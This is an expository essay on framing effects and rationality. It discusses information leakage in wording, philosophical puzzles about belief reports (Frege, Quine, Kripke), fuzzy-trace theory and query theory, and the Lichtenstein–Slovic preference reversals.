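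The inference follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen its effect. Let C be some background fact, such as the cup having been full, and let "A" and "B" be the two things the speaker might say. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, show that:

if P("A" given C) > P("A" given not C), then P(C given "A") > P(C given "B")

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cup is equally likely to have been full or empty. Speakers say "half empty" 60% of the time if it was full and 20% of the time if it was empty, and otherwise say "half full". A listener who hears "half empty" should put the chance that the cup was full at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, and one who hears "half full" should put it at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33%. "Half empty" is more informative in this example because speakers use it less often. McKenzie and Nelson's listeners likewise drew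 stronger conclusions from "half empty" than from "half full".

A speaker's choice of description can also reveal their opinion. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people playing the role of research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later asked people to describe a team's record to a manager, and found that they were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason, beyond the numbers, to think well of the team.

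These results show that people make such inferences, but the inferences might not cause framing effects. Leong and colleagues tested this in 2017 using descriptions of a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". One group rated how valuable the player was and showed the usual framing effect. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading "made" than after reading "missed". Each person in a third group read one of these estimates, along with the full statement that the player made 40% and missed 60%. They rated the player higher if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to produce a similar effect.

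In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how well players usually shoot. The same people were as susceptible as everyone else to the wording of a medical treatment's results. The theory would predict both findings.

So it is reasonable to react to a frame if speakers tend to choose it under particular conditions that matter to the decision and that the listener doesn't already know about. The beef label from earlier may be an example. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the view that "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. But if every shop prints "lean" whatever it sells, P("lean") is the same for good and bad beef, and shoppers learn nothing from the label. Participants in an experiment learn nothing from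 the wording either, because the researcher assigns it at random. They usually don't know this, so they understandably treat the text as they would treat ordinary speech.

It is much less clear that leakage explains the disease problem. In each version, both options are worded the same way, either as lives saved or as deaths. If "saved" signals that the speaker thinks well of the programmes, that applies to both the sure option and the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what listeners could learn from a speaker's gain wording that would favour the sure option in particular.

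### Logical and informational equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true while the other is false. They are informationally equivalent if, in addition, a listener can't learn anything relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent but often not informationally equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue that only informationally equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision.

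Two logically equivalent descriptions, A and B, can justify different decisions because the participant learns that somebody said "A", which is not equivalent to somebody having said "B". If an experimenter could convey the fact alone, without any wording, A and B couldn't justify different decisions, since anything that follows from one also follows from the other.

Under this stricter standard, many attribute framing effects are not good evidence of irrationality, including some involving beef labels and survival rates. The effect in the disease problem is harder to defend as rational. If "200 will be saved" means "at least 200 will be saved", as Mandel hypothesizes, then the two versions aren't logically equivalent, because it doesn't follow that at least 400 will die. But the effect persisted in the larger studies when "exactly" was added, so this can be only part of the explanation.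 Incomplete descriptions account for more of the effect, since completing them cut the gap in DeKay's experiment from 24 points to 10.

Those 10 points are the best evidence that wording alone changes risky choices. Both versions state what happens to everyone at risk, and nobody has identified anything else a listener could reasonably infer from them that favours one option. DeKay's refined scores may explain why "not saved" sounds milder than "none saved", but they don't give people a reason to choose differently.

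## Belief reports and the swapping of equivalent descriptions

If rewording complete descriptions still changes people's choices by 10 points, either people are making a mistake or description invariance is too strict a requirement. Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem since 1892, when Gottlob Frege asked how someone can believe something about an object under one name and doubt it under another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for Venus, the first for when it appears in the evening and the second for when it appears in the morning. Someone who doesn't know that both are the same planet can rationally believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is.

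Outside belief reports, swapping the names doesn't change whether a sentence is true. "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" must both be true or both be false, because they are about the same object. After "she believes that", the same swap can make a true sentence false. Philosophers call this kind of position in a sentence an opaque context.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out the puzzle with Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent. She accepts the sentences "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". Three plausible assumptions then cause trouble:

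- Someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it on reflection believes what it expresses.
- A rational person does not believe both a proposition and its negation.
- Two names for one thing can replace each other after "believes that" without changing whether the report is true.

Together they imply that Lois is irrational, since she would believe both that Superman is strong and that Superman is not strong. But she has not reasoned badly, and thinking harder would not help her. The usual response is to give up the assumption that names for the same person can be swapped in belief reports. If "the programme that saves 200" and "the programme under which 400 die" cannot be swapped either, someone could like one and dislike the other without contradicting herself.

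### Ortcutt and Pierre

Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) describes Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks the man is a spy. Ralph is also sure that a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he knows of vaguely and once saw at the beach, is not a spy, but the two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

Quine solves this by separating believing that something is so from believing something of a particular person. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is. These reports are opaque. But Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and this report is true whatever we call Ortcutt, because it relates Ralph to the man himself. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine doesn't count this as a contradiction, since Ralph does not believe of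 anyone that he both is and isn't a spy.

Whether an attitude persists when the wording changes therefore depends partly on how we report the attitude. Quine treats wishing and striving in the same way, so the point should extend to preferences. A respondent may favour a programme when she thinks of the survivors and oppose the same programme when she thinks of the dead, just as Ralph both suspects and trusts the same man.

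Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) makes it harder to blame puzzles about belief reports on the swapping of names. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about London and concludes "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He now says "London is not pretty", but he stands by his French sentence because he thinks Londres is another city. Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

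Kripke finds every answer unsatisfactory. If Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, he must have changed his mind, but he hasn't. If he doesn't believe that London is ugly, then neither do his neighbours, who use the same English words on the same evidence. Denying him both beliefs combines these problems. Granting him both implies that he contradicts himself, though he could be a leading logician and still not notice, since he "lacks information, not logical acumen". The argument uses only the assumption about sincere acceptance and ordinary translation, without swapping one English name for another.

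Another of Kripke's examples involves no translation. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. Because he doubts that politicians are musical, he assumes they are two men, but they are the same man. Peter can accept "Paderewski had musical talent" in one conversation and reject it in another. So a rational person can give different answers even to the same sentence about the same man.

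Kripke concludes that our normal ways of attributing beliefs may break down in such cases. He does not conclude that Pierre has no beliefs about London. That would be an odd conclusion, because each of Pierre's answers is stable and fits the rest of what he says and does. Pierre's case therefore counts against inferring that an agent has no beliefs just because its answers conflict. It gives weaker support for attributing beliefs to an agent whose answers change with the wording and don't fit the rest of what it says and does.

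### Three accounts of what a person believes

Frege answered that a name has both a reference, the thing it names, and a sense, a way of presenting that thing. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express different thoughts because the names present Venus in different ways. On this view, a rational person has to take the same attitude to two sentences only when they express the same thought.

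This account fits Lois well, but has trouble with other reports. Suppose Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics". We can't tell from his "I" how Alice thinks of him. And someone who reports that many people believe this about Smith can't be describing how each of them thinks of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions attempts to fix this by requiring only that the ways of thinking be suitably similar, but it is hard to say how similar. Kripke adds that a difference in the facts people associate with two names can't be the whole explanation. Pierre could know both "Londres" and "London" as the name of a capital containing the Queen's palace and still think they are different cities, as long as he also thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries.

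Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames instead hold that what Lois believes consists only of the man and the property of being strong. On their view, she therefore believes that Clark Kent is strong. That report is true but misleading, because listeners will expect her to accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". In the same way, "John is sober today" is true of a man who never drinks, though it suggests that he sometimes does.

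Salmon and Soames hold that swapping two names for the same thing doesn't change the content of a belief, but can change the way a person believes it. They revise the second assumption so that believing a proposition and its negation is irrational when the person believes both in the same way. The main drawback is that their view implies ordinary speakers are wrong about many belief reports. Most people think it is false that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong, and show no sign of having confused a misleading statement with a false one. David Braun, who agrees with Salmon and Soames about content, doubts that ordinary speakers convey information about ways of believing at all.

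Robert Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. If exactly 600 people are at risk, "200 live" and "400 die" are true in the same worlds, so they have the same content and nobody can believe one without the other. Someone who accepts only one of the sentences may not know what the other expresses, or her beliefs may be divided into compartments, with different ones guiding her answers to the two sentences. Either way, the belief is by definition the same under both descriptions, and the inconsistency lies in how she gets from her beliefs to her answers.

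Mathematical truths pose a difficulty because they hold in every possible world and so all have the same content. Anyone who believes that 7 + 5 = 12 would also believe Fermat's Last Theorem, and people who doubted the theorem would have to have been unsure what the sentence expressed. This seems forced. It is no more convincing for the disease problem, which compartments explain better, since readers know what "400 people will die" means.

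Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, also uses possible worlds, but argues that the words after "believes that" do not always give the content of the belief. He imagines a world where Bristol has been made beautiful and renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it "Londres", while London has decayed into slums. Everything Pierre believes fits this world. But London is ugly in it, so what Pierre believes can't be the proposition that London is pretty. Lewis thinks Pierre's belief is about whatever plays a certain role in his life, such as being the city he heard about in France. This makes Pierre consistent, but it means we can't infer his beliefs directly from the sentences he accepts.

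All three accounts allow Lois to respond differently to the two names. They differ on whether she has a different belief for each name or has one belief that she holds or expresses in different ways. So a change in someone's answers doesn't show that their belief has changed unless we also assume a theory of what beliefs are.

### How hard an equivalence is to see

Frege also offered a test for whether two sentences express the same thought. Hawkins (2022), in *Frege's Epistemic Criterion of Thought Individuation*, puts it roughly this way: anyone who understands both sentences and judges whether one is true must immediately judge the other the same way. Equivalences can be ranked by how far they fall short of this standard.

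Discovering that Hesperus is Phosphorus takes astronomy, not just reflection. Until someone learns this, she can rationally give different answers to questions that differ only in which name they use, however intelligent and careful she is.

Some descriptions can be shown to be equivalent by calculation, without further facts. If 200 of 600 people live, subtraction shows that 400 die. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses this step to explain the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues. Its model treats choices as descriptions, so it can represent a person who hasn't recognized that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent.

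Failing to see that two descriptions are equivalent is a better excuse for answering them differently when the equivalence is hard to work out. A rational person could doubt Fermat's Last Theorem while accepting the axioms it follows from, because the proof took mathematicians centuries to find. Subtracting 200 from 600 takes a second, so the excuse is weak for someone who has both numbers in front of her. The excuse is stronger for someone who sees only "200 people will be saved", because nothing prompts her to do the subtraction.

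Frege thought that "The Greeks defeated the Persians" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks" express the same thought. He said the same of "this dog howled" and "this cur howled", although "cur" adds contempt. A person who understands both sentences in a pair has no good reason to believe only one. She may like the dog less after hearing it called a cur, perhaps because the speaker's choice of word suggests something about the animal, but this shouldn't affect whether she thinks it howled.

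A person can understand two equivalent sentences without realizing that they are equivalent. "Furze" and "gorse" are names for the same shrub, but Kripke points out that an English speaker could learn them separately, use both normally and wonder whether they are two plants. By Frege's test, the words would then differ in sense, although most people consider them synonyms.

Formatting changes, such as an extra line break or a label "A" instead of "1", normally give a reader nothing new to investigate or work out. Different answers are hard to defend when only the formatting differs, unless the formatting carries information, as when capital letters signal urgency. Some of the changes researchers make to language models' prompts are formatting changes, and others are closer to paraphrase.

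The order is only approximate, because the difficulty depends on the person as well as the sentences. For an astronomer, Hesperus and Phosphorus are as easy to match as "dog" and "cur". To judge someone's rationality, we need to know whether she herself accepts that the two descriptions are of the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman's requirement is slightly stricter, since it also covers descriptions that a person would match on reflection but hasn't yet. It exempts Pierre, who can't find his mistake by reflecting, but applies to almost everyone who reads the disease problem.

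### Logics that allow framed beliefs

Standard logics of belief can't represent framing. In the tradition begun by Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds compatible with her beliefs, so she believes every logical consequence of what she believes. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) instead proposes a hyperintensional logic, which can distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds.

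Berto and Özgün's main example is a physician who favours surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate but not surgery with 10% mortality in the first month. The physician has the concept of mortality and easily understands both sentences. Berto and Özgün suggest that the physician is not thinking about death when reading about survival.

To capture this, they give each sentence a topic as well as a set of worlds in which it is true. They also distinguish working memory, which holds the little that a person is thinking about now, from long-term memory, which holds everything she has stored. A person actively believes a sentence if it passes two tests:

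1. It is true in every world that the information in her working memory leaves open.
2. Its topic is part of the topic she is thinking about.

She passively believes a sentence if it passes the same tests with all her memories combined.

Suppose a reader of the disease problem considers three possible results of the sure option: 200 people live and 400 die, 300 live and 300 die, or all 600 die. She reads "200 people will be saved" and takes it to mean exactly 200, which leaves only the first result possible. She is thinking only about survival, although her long-term memory also covers the topic of death.

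| Sentence | Kind of belief | True in every open world? | Topic covered? | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "200 live" | Active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "400 die" | Active | Yes | No | No |
| "400 die" | Passive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "200 live if and only if 400 die" | Active | Yes | No | No |
| "200 live if and only if 400 die" | Passive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reader passively believes that 400 people will die and that the two descriptions match, but has neither belief in mind. If she starts thinking about death as well as survival, she actively believes both descriptions and that they match. In this logic, she can actively believe one description without the other only while she isn't thinking about both topics.

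Awareness logics give the agent a list of sentences she is aware of, and she explicitly believes only sentences on the list. The list can contain any sentences, so these logics can represent someone who believes that John is tall and handsome but not that he is handsome and tall. Berto and Özgün think this is too permissive for their purpose, though it could be useful for modelling the effects of presentation order. Neighbourhood semantics, another approach, is too restrictive. It lets people miss some consequences of their beliefs, but it still attaches belief to sets of worlds, so anyone who believes a sentence must believe every equivalent one.

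Berto and Özgün's logic is also limited, because it can represent a person's failure to think of something but not her failure to work it out. In this logic, anyone who actively believes something also believes whatever follows from it a priori, provided she is thinking about the right topic. A person thinking about the equations in Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore believe the theorem at once.

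It also has mixed success with the experiments on complete descriptions. Berto and Özgün hold that "not" adds no topic, since "John isn't handsome" is about John's looks just as "John is handsome" is. If so, "200 saved and 400 not saved" is only about saving, and "400 die and 200 do not die" is only about dying. This difference in topic allows for the 10-point gap that DeKay found between such descriptions. Druckman's sentence uses both "saved" and "die", so it raises both topics, and the framing effect disappeared when it was used.

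But "400 die" and "200 do not die" should then have the same topic too. In DeKay's experiment, the sure option was 22 points more popular with the second description than with the first, which a difference in topic can't easily explain. Berto and Özgün accept that framing has other sources, such as emphasis and association. Their logic covers only beliefs, so it would need a further theory to explain how having death in mind changes a choice.

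### Where the analogy with Frege's puzzle stops

Pierre needs one fact to resolve his conflict, that Londres is London. Readers of the disease problem already have all the facts, because the text gives the total at risk. They are more like the physician who isn't thinking about mortality.

Someone who sees only one version makes only one choice, so she hasn't contradicted herself. But the framing gap suggests that some people like her would have chosen differently under the other wording. Limited working memory can explain this, and perhaps excuse it, but ignorance of an identity can't.

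People who see both versions can usually tell that they match, but only experiments can show whether this makes their choices consistent. If someone recognises the match and still believes only one of the descriptions, the theories of content no longer explain how she could be rational. For Frege, the two descriptions may express different thoughts, but her beliefs still conflict because she accepts that both are true or neither is. On Stalnaker's view, she knows what both sentences express and has connected the compartments. Salmon and Soames's principle counts contradictory beliefs as irrational when they are held in the same way, but it doesn't cover someone who knows that two ways of believing concern the same thing. It needs an extra condition to cover her, because Lois would clearly be irrational if she learned who Superman was and kept both of her opinions about his strength.

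There is more room for disagreement about preferences. In a talk abstract, *Framing decisions*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez says that it can be rational to value an outcome differently depending on how it is framed. Someone might accept that both versions of the disease problem describe the same deaths, and still think it right to give those deaths more weight when the wording draws attention to them. Preferences would then be opaque even for someone who knew the descriptions matched. Frege's puzzle doesn't support such a strong claim, because Lois's excuse is that she doesn't know Clark Kent is Superman.

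## Gist representation as an explanation of framing

Wording affects even readers who have all the facts. The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain this with fuzzy-trace theory. They propose that people base most choices on a simplified meaning of the options, even when they know the exact numbers.

### From the text to a choice

In the theory, a reader forms two memories of a text at the same time. A verbatim representation keeps the exact words and numbers, and a gist representation keeps the bare meaning. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, cites memory experiments against psychologists' earlier assumption that people extract the meaning from the words and then forget the words. After reading "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table", people sometimes think they also read "The bird is under the table". Soon after reading, how well someone remembers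 the original sentences doesn't predict whether they will make this mistake, so the two memories seem to be separate.

A number can have several gists. The simplest gist of "200 people will be saved" is that some people are saved. A more precise gist compares amounts, such as whether more or fewer people are saved. The most precise representation is the number itself. Adults try the simplest gist first and move to a more precise one only if the simplest doesn't distinguish the options. They then apply a value from long-term memory, such as "saving some people is better than saving none."

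| Wording | Gist of the sure option | Gist of the gamble | Stored value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Some are saved | Some are saved, or none are | Saving some is better than saving none | Sure option |
| Deaths | Some die | Some die, or none do | None dying is better than some dying | Gamble |

Under each wording, both options include "some", so "some" can't decide the choice. The options differ in the gamble's other possible result, which is bad when the wording is about lives saved (nobody is saved) and good when it is about deaths (nobody dies). The two stored values don't conflict, and most people who care about human life probably hold both.

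*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) applies the same steps to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. In terms of gist, the first choice is between some money and a gamble on some or none, so people take the certain million. In the second, both options offer some or none, so people compare less money with more and choose the chance of $5 million. Explaining both puzzles with the same steps counts in the theory's favour, although prospect theory explains both too.

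### Taking parts out of the gamble

Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make the same prediction for the standard disease problem, so researchers have altered the gamble to make the predictions differ. In the version worded in terms of lives saved, the gamble has a zero part (a 2/3 chance of saving nobody) and a non-zero part (a 1/3 chance of saving all 600).

In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has no value, so removing the zero part of the gamble's description should change nothing. By the earlier calculation, the sure gain would still score 106 and the gamble 93. In fuzzy-trace theory, both options would then mean "some saved", so the framing effect should disappear. Removing the non-zero part leaves a choice between "some saved" and "none saved", which should strengthen the effect. This second test is less informative because prospect theory also predicts a stronger effect if people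 take the text literally. A 2/3 chance of saving nobody would score 0, compared with 106 for the sure gain.

Reyna and Brainerd found both results in their original experiments. They stated the missing part of the gamble in the introduction to the problem so that participants wouldn't have to guess it. They also tried replacing the numbers with vague words, offering a choice between saving some people and "some probability" of saving some or none. The framing effect persisted, and it was largest when the text gave neither amounts nor probabilities. Prospect theory can still explain why "saved" and "die" lead to different choices here, because the words suggest different reference points. It less easily explains why the effect would grow when there are no numbers to which the curved value function can apply.

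They also found that the framing effect disappeared when people learned that their choice would be carried out many times. Reyna argues that this happens because repetition removes the possibility of saving nobody. But over many repetitions the gamble will save close to a third of the people at risk, so its outcome is almost certain. Most theories of risky choice would therefore also predict a smaller effect, which makes this result weaker evidence for the gist explanation.

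Kühberger and Tanner ran an independent test in 2010 with 558 people from the United States and Europe. Each participant read four environmental problems, all with the same wording and the same version of the gamble. In one problem, a disease threatened 12 species of fish, and the sure option would save four of them. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. DeKay's American experiment included the same comparisons. The table gives the framing gaps in percentage points.

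| Study | Whole gamble | Zero part removed | Non-zero part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger and Tanner | 31 | −4 | 55 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 21 | −4 | 46 |
| DeKay | 24 | −7 | 71 |

The small negative gaps are within the range of chance, so in three samples from different countries the effect disappears when the text leaves out a part to which prospect theory assigns no value. This is strong evidence that the curved value function does not produce the effect. It does not rule out a reference point, which Reyna (2023), in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, keeps as part of fuzzy-trace theory.

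It is weaker evidence for gist in particular. The explicated valence account, in which all that matters is whether each description mentions something good, something bad or both, predicts the same results in all three columns. So does the hypothesis that people read "200" as "at least 200". Participants may have read it that way in Kühberger and Tanner's study, because the materials left them to work out the missing part.

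In a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues, with 906 people, the sure option saved 10 sick children. The gamble was a 25% chance of saving all of them, with 32, 40 or 48 children sick, so it saved 8, 10 or 12 on average. With the zero part removed, the gists are tied, and according to Reyna people then fall back on the numbers. They should therefore have chosen the gamble more often when it saved 12 on average than when it saved 8. The share choosing it rose only from 56% to 60% under the gain wording and from 57% to 58% under the loss wording, although each participant saw all three versions. Zhou and colleagues take people's indifference to the numbers as support for gist, but in this condition it seems to count against the theory. This is not a severe test, though, because a difference of two children is easy to overlook.

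### Complete descriptions and loose predictions

Broniatowski and Reyna (2018), in *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory*, turned the verbal theory into a mathematical model in which people encode several representations of each option at once and often choose using the simplest usable one. They applied it to variations on framing problems and on Allais's puzzle. This wide range of applications doesn't favor gist over other explanations. Their review covers seven variants of the framing problem, and DeKay and Dou's simple scoring of good and bad descriptions reproduces the results of all seven.

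The theory does worse with complete descriptions. If the text states that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, the gist of the sure option is that some are saved and some are not. Comparing some saved with none saved still favours the sure option, but the gamble might leave nobody unsaved, which favours the gamble. The two comparisons cancel out under either wording, so the theory predicts no framing effect, but DeKay found a gap of 10 points between the wordings.

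DeKay also had to write three versions of the theory, because it did not specify how people compare "some not saved" with "none saved". The first version follows Broniatowski and Reyna's statements, which imply that none saved is better, though that is hard to believe. In the second the two are tied, and in the third some not saved is better. When both options state only the good outcome, as in a choice between "200 people will be saved" and "a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved", the first version predicts a reversed framing effect, the second predicts no effect, and the third predicts a normal but weaker effect. The observed effect was about 16 points in the normal direction, which fits the third version, but DeKay added that version after registering the study's predictions.

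DeKay compared the theories on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower values are better. When the models had no separate term for the wording, so that each theory had to account for the framing effect itself, the three gist versions had values of 7750, 7600 and 7581. The original valence scores had a value of 7619, worse than two of the gist versions. The refined valence scores, which treat "400 not saved" as milder than "none saved", did best, with 7527.

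The word "some" is also a problem for the theory, because it must mean "some and possibly all" to cover the case where all 600 people are saved. On that reading, "some are saved" leaves open that everyone lives, and "some die" leaves open that everyone dies. The two sure options would then no longer be equivalent at the level of gist, and part of the effect could come from this difference rather than from the contrast with "none".

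Taken alone, the contrast between some and none also implies, implausibly, that people would rather save one person for certain than take a 99% chance of saving 600. Reyna avoids this by arguing that people register expected value at the same time, and reports that the preference for saving 200 people for certain weakens when the gamble could save 630. This is plausible, but the outcome then depends on how much weight people give each representation. Unless researchers fix the weights in advance, the theory can fit either a strong framing effect or a weak one.

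### Framing effects that grow with age and experience

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that framing effects grow as children get older. Reyna and Brainerd expected this because people rely more on gist as they grow up. Traditional theories of development hold that children progress from intuition to calculation, which suggests that framing effects should shrink with age. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children responded to the differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while older children did.

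In some framing tasks, children choose between prizes on a spinner. A young child who gets five toys and has to give back two treats the result as three toys. The same result starts to feel like a loss to an older child.

Other errors also become more common with age. When young children are told that Paul is a friend of Harry and Harry is a friend of Sam, they correctly deny that Paul must be a friend of Sam. Older children more often say that he is, apparently because they know more about how friendships work.

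*The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* describes the evidence on children as mixed. It cites a 2005 study by Schlottmann and Tring, who used a different method and found framing effects at age five. The method may well matter, because the children in some of Reyna's tasks could see what they stood to lose. Like the shoppers who had tasted the beef, they had less need to rely on the description.

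*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* extends the prediction to professionals. Intelligence agents, college students and adults past college age made choices in 30 risky problems with gain and loss wordings. The agents, who make risky decisions for a living, showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. Their employers had also selected and trained them, so the comparison can't show that experience caused the difference.

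Age matters less among adults in general. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis by Best and Charness of 18 studies with more than 3,000 people. Older adults were somewhat more cautious than younger ones under gain wording, at least in some scenarios, but did not differ from them under loss wording. This makes the framing effect slightly larger in older adults, the direction Reyna would expect.

### The order of thoughts and mixtures of strategies

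Query theory explains framing without gist. It proposes that people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what favors the sure option and what favors the gamble, and answering them from memory. They answer the first question most fully because the thoughts it brings up interfere with recalling others. Reading "200 people will be saved" might lead someone to consider the merits of the sure option first.

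Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers on risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices among options with several attributes. The wording changed the order of people's thoughts by d = 0.34. The framing effect was d = 0.92 when people followed their usual order and d = 0.39 when researchers reversed it, which suggests that order accounts for more than half of the effect in these tasks. Because the researchers controlled the order, this is better evidence that order influences choices than a correlation between thoughts and choices would be. The share could be different in the disease problem, where the framing effect is smaller. Asking people to start with the gamble's merits may also hint that the gamble is the better choice.

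Gist and query order could both play a part, since a reader's first thought may well be a gist. In *Formal Models of Differential Framing Effects in Decision Making Under Risk*, Huizenga, Zadelaar and colleagues (2023) compared a hybrid model with formal versions of prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory and a theory of fast and slow thinking, though they did not include query theory. In one of their problems, a participant starts with 30 units of money and can either keep 6 for certain (described as losing 24 in the other wording) or take a 20% chance of keeping everything. The hybrid model, which combines the gist of the options with the probability of winning, described most people's choices best. The data also support the developmental prediction, as the youngest participants chose similarly under both wordings and the difference grew with age.

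Reyna objects that the hybrid model takes its prediction of the framing effect from fuzzy-trace theory. Its probability component is there mainly because it fits the data, and across studies a higher chance of winning has sometimes made people more willing to gamble and sometimes less. This is a fair criticism of the hybrid as an explanation, but gist alone still describes most individuals less well than gist plus something else.

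### Whether a framing effect can show understanding

If fuzzy-trace theory is even partly right, a changed answer can be a sign that the reader has understood the text. To show the effect in the way the theory describes, she must understand that the programmes decide whether people live or die, and she must care. Reyna points out that someone who represented the options as "some" and "none" but placed no value on human life would have no reason to prefer either. On this account, the reader's choice changes because she applies the same value to two different summaries, so the change does not show that she has no attitudes.

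The argument defends her attitude towards human life better than her preference between the programmes. "Saving some is better than saving none" stays the same under both wordings, but her ranking of the sure option and the gamble changes. She may have no settled ranking of two programmes that each save 200 people on average until someone asks for one. Query theory leads to a similar division between the reasons, which are already in memory, and the ranking, which depends on which reasons come to mind first. Both accounts are compatible with Slovic's view that people construct many preferences while answering.

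A framing effect on its own is also poor evidence of understanding, because someone who merely found "saved" a pleasant word and "die" an unpleasant one could make much the same choices. The case for gist in people rests on further evidence. For example, people remember reading sentences they never read, and the framing effect grows during childhood, when children's grasp of meaning is improving in other ways.

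Reyna also argues that gist-based biases are often useful, citing evidence that people who show them also make healthier choices. A teenager who thinks "no risk is better than some risk" will refuse a dare that they might accept after a careful calculation. This is a good defence of thinking in categories when one possible result is catastrophic. It is a weaker defence of the choices in the disease problem, where the same habit leads people to favour the sure option under one wording and reject it under the other.

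## Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Framing experiments change how the options are described but ask the same question. Researchers can also keep the description the same and change the question, for example by asking for a price instead of a choice. If people work out their ranking of the options while answering, the type of question could affect that ranking as much as the description does.

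The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. Each pair had a P-bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, with a low chance of a large prize. One of their pairs was:

- P-bet: 35/36 chance of winning $4, 1/36 chance of losing $1
- $-bet: 11/36 chance of winning $16, 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The expected values are almost equal: (35 × 4 − 1)/36 ≈ $3.86 for the P-bet and (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.5)/36 ≈ $3.85 for the $-bet. Participants first chose one gamble from each pair. Later they saw each gamble alone and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other.

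Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted that people would choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, because in their earlier research people's choices had mostly followed the chances of winning, while their prices had mostly followed the size of the payoffs. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) priced the $-bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal.

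### From the laboratory to the casino

In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where patrons gambled with their own money. Patrons who chose the P-bet still priced the $-bet higher roughly four times in five, and the opposite reversal was again uncommon. So neither imaginary stakes nor inexperience with gambling seems to explain the result.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away and listed 13 possible explanations. The economic ones included weak incentives, changes in participants' behaviour as their winnings grew, and indifference between the gambles. The psychological ones included a habit of asking for more than one would accept, misjudged probabilities, the effort of deciding, and rules of thumb that compare gambles on one feature at a time. They also considered confusion, unsophisticated participants,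 and the possibility that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

Grether and Plott designed their experiments to rule these explanations out. They paid participants for one decision drawn at random, so that winnings would not build up. They also let participants say they didn't care which gamble they got, but hardly anyone did. Without real incentives, people who chose the P-bet priced the $-bet higher 56% of the time, and people who chose the $-bet priced the P-bet higher about 10% of the time. With real incentives, the figures were 70% and 13%, so paying people did not reduce the effect. The one explanation Grether and Plott could not reject was that people process the same gambles differently when choosing than when pricing. They found it unsatisfying because it makes preferences depend on context.

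### Circular preferences and inflated prices

A preference reversal can occur even when someone reports her preferences accurately. Suppose she prefers the $-bet to £8, £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. She will price the $-bet above £8 and the P-bet below £8, but choose the P-bet. Her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, but procedure invariance holds. Regret theory allows such preferences because it assumes that how people feel about an outcome depends on what the rejected option would have given them.

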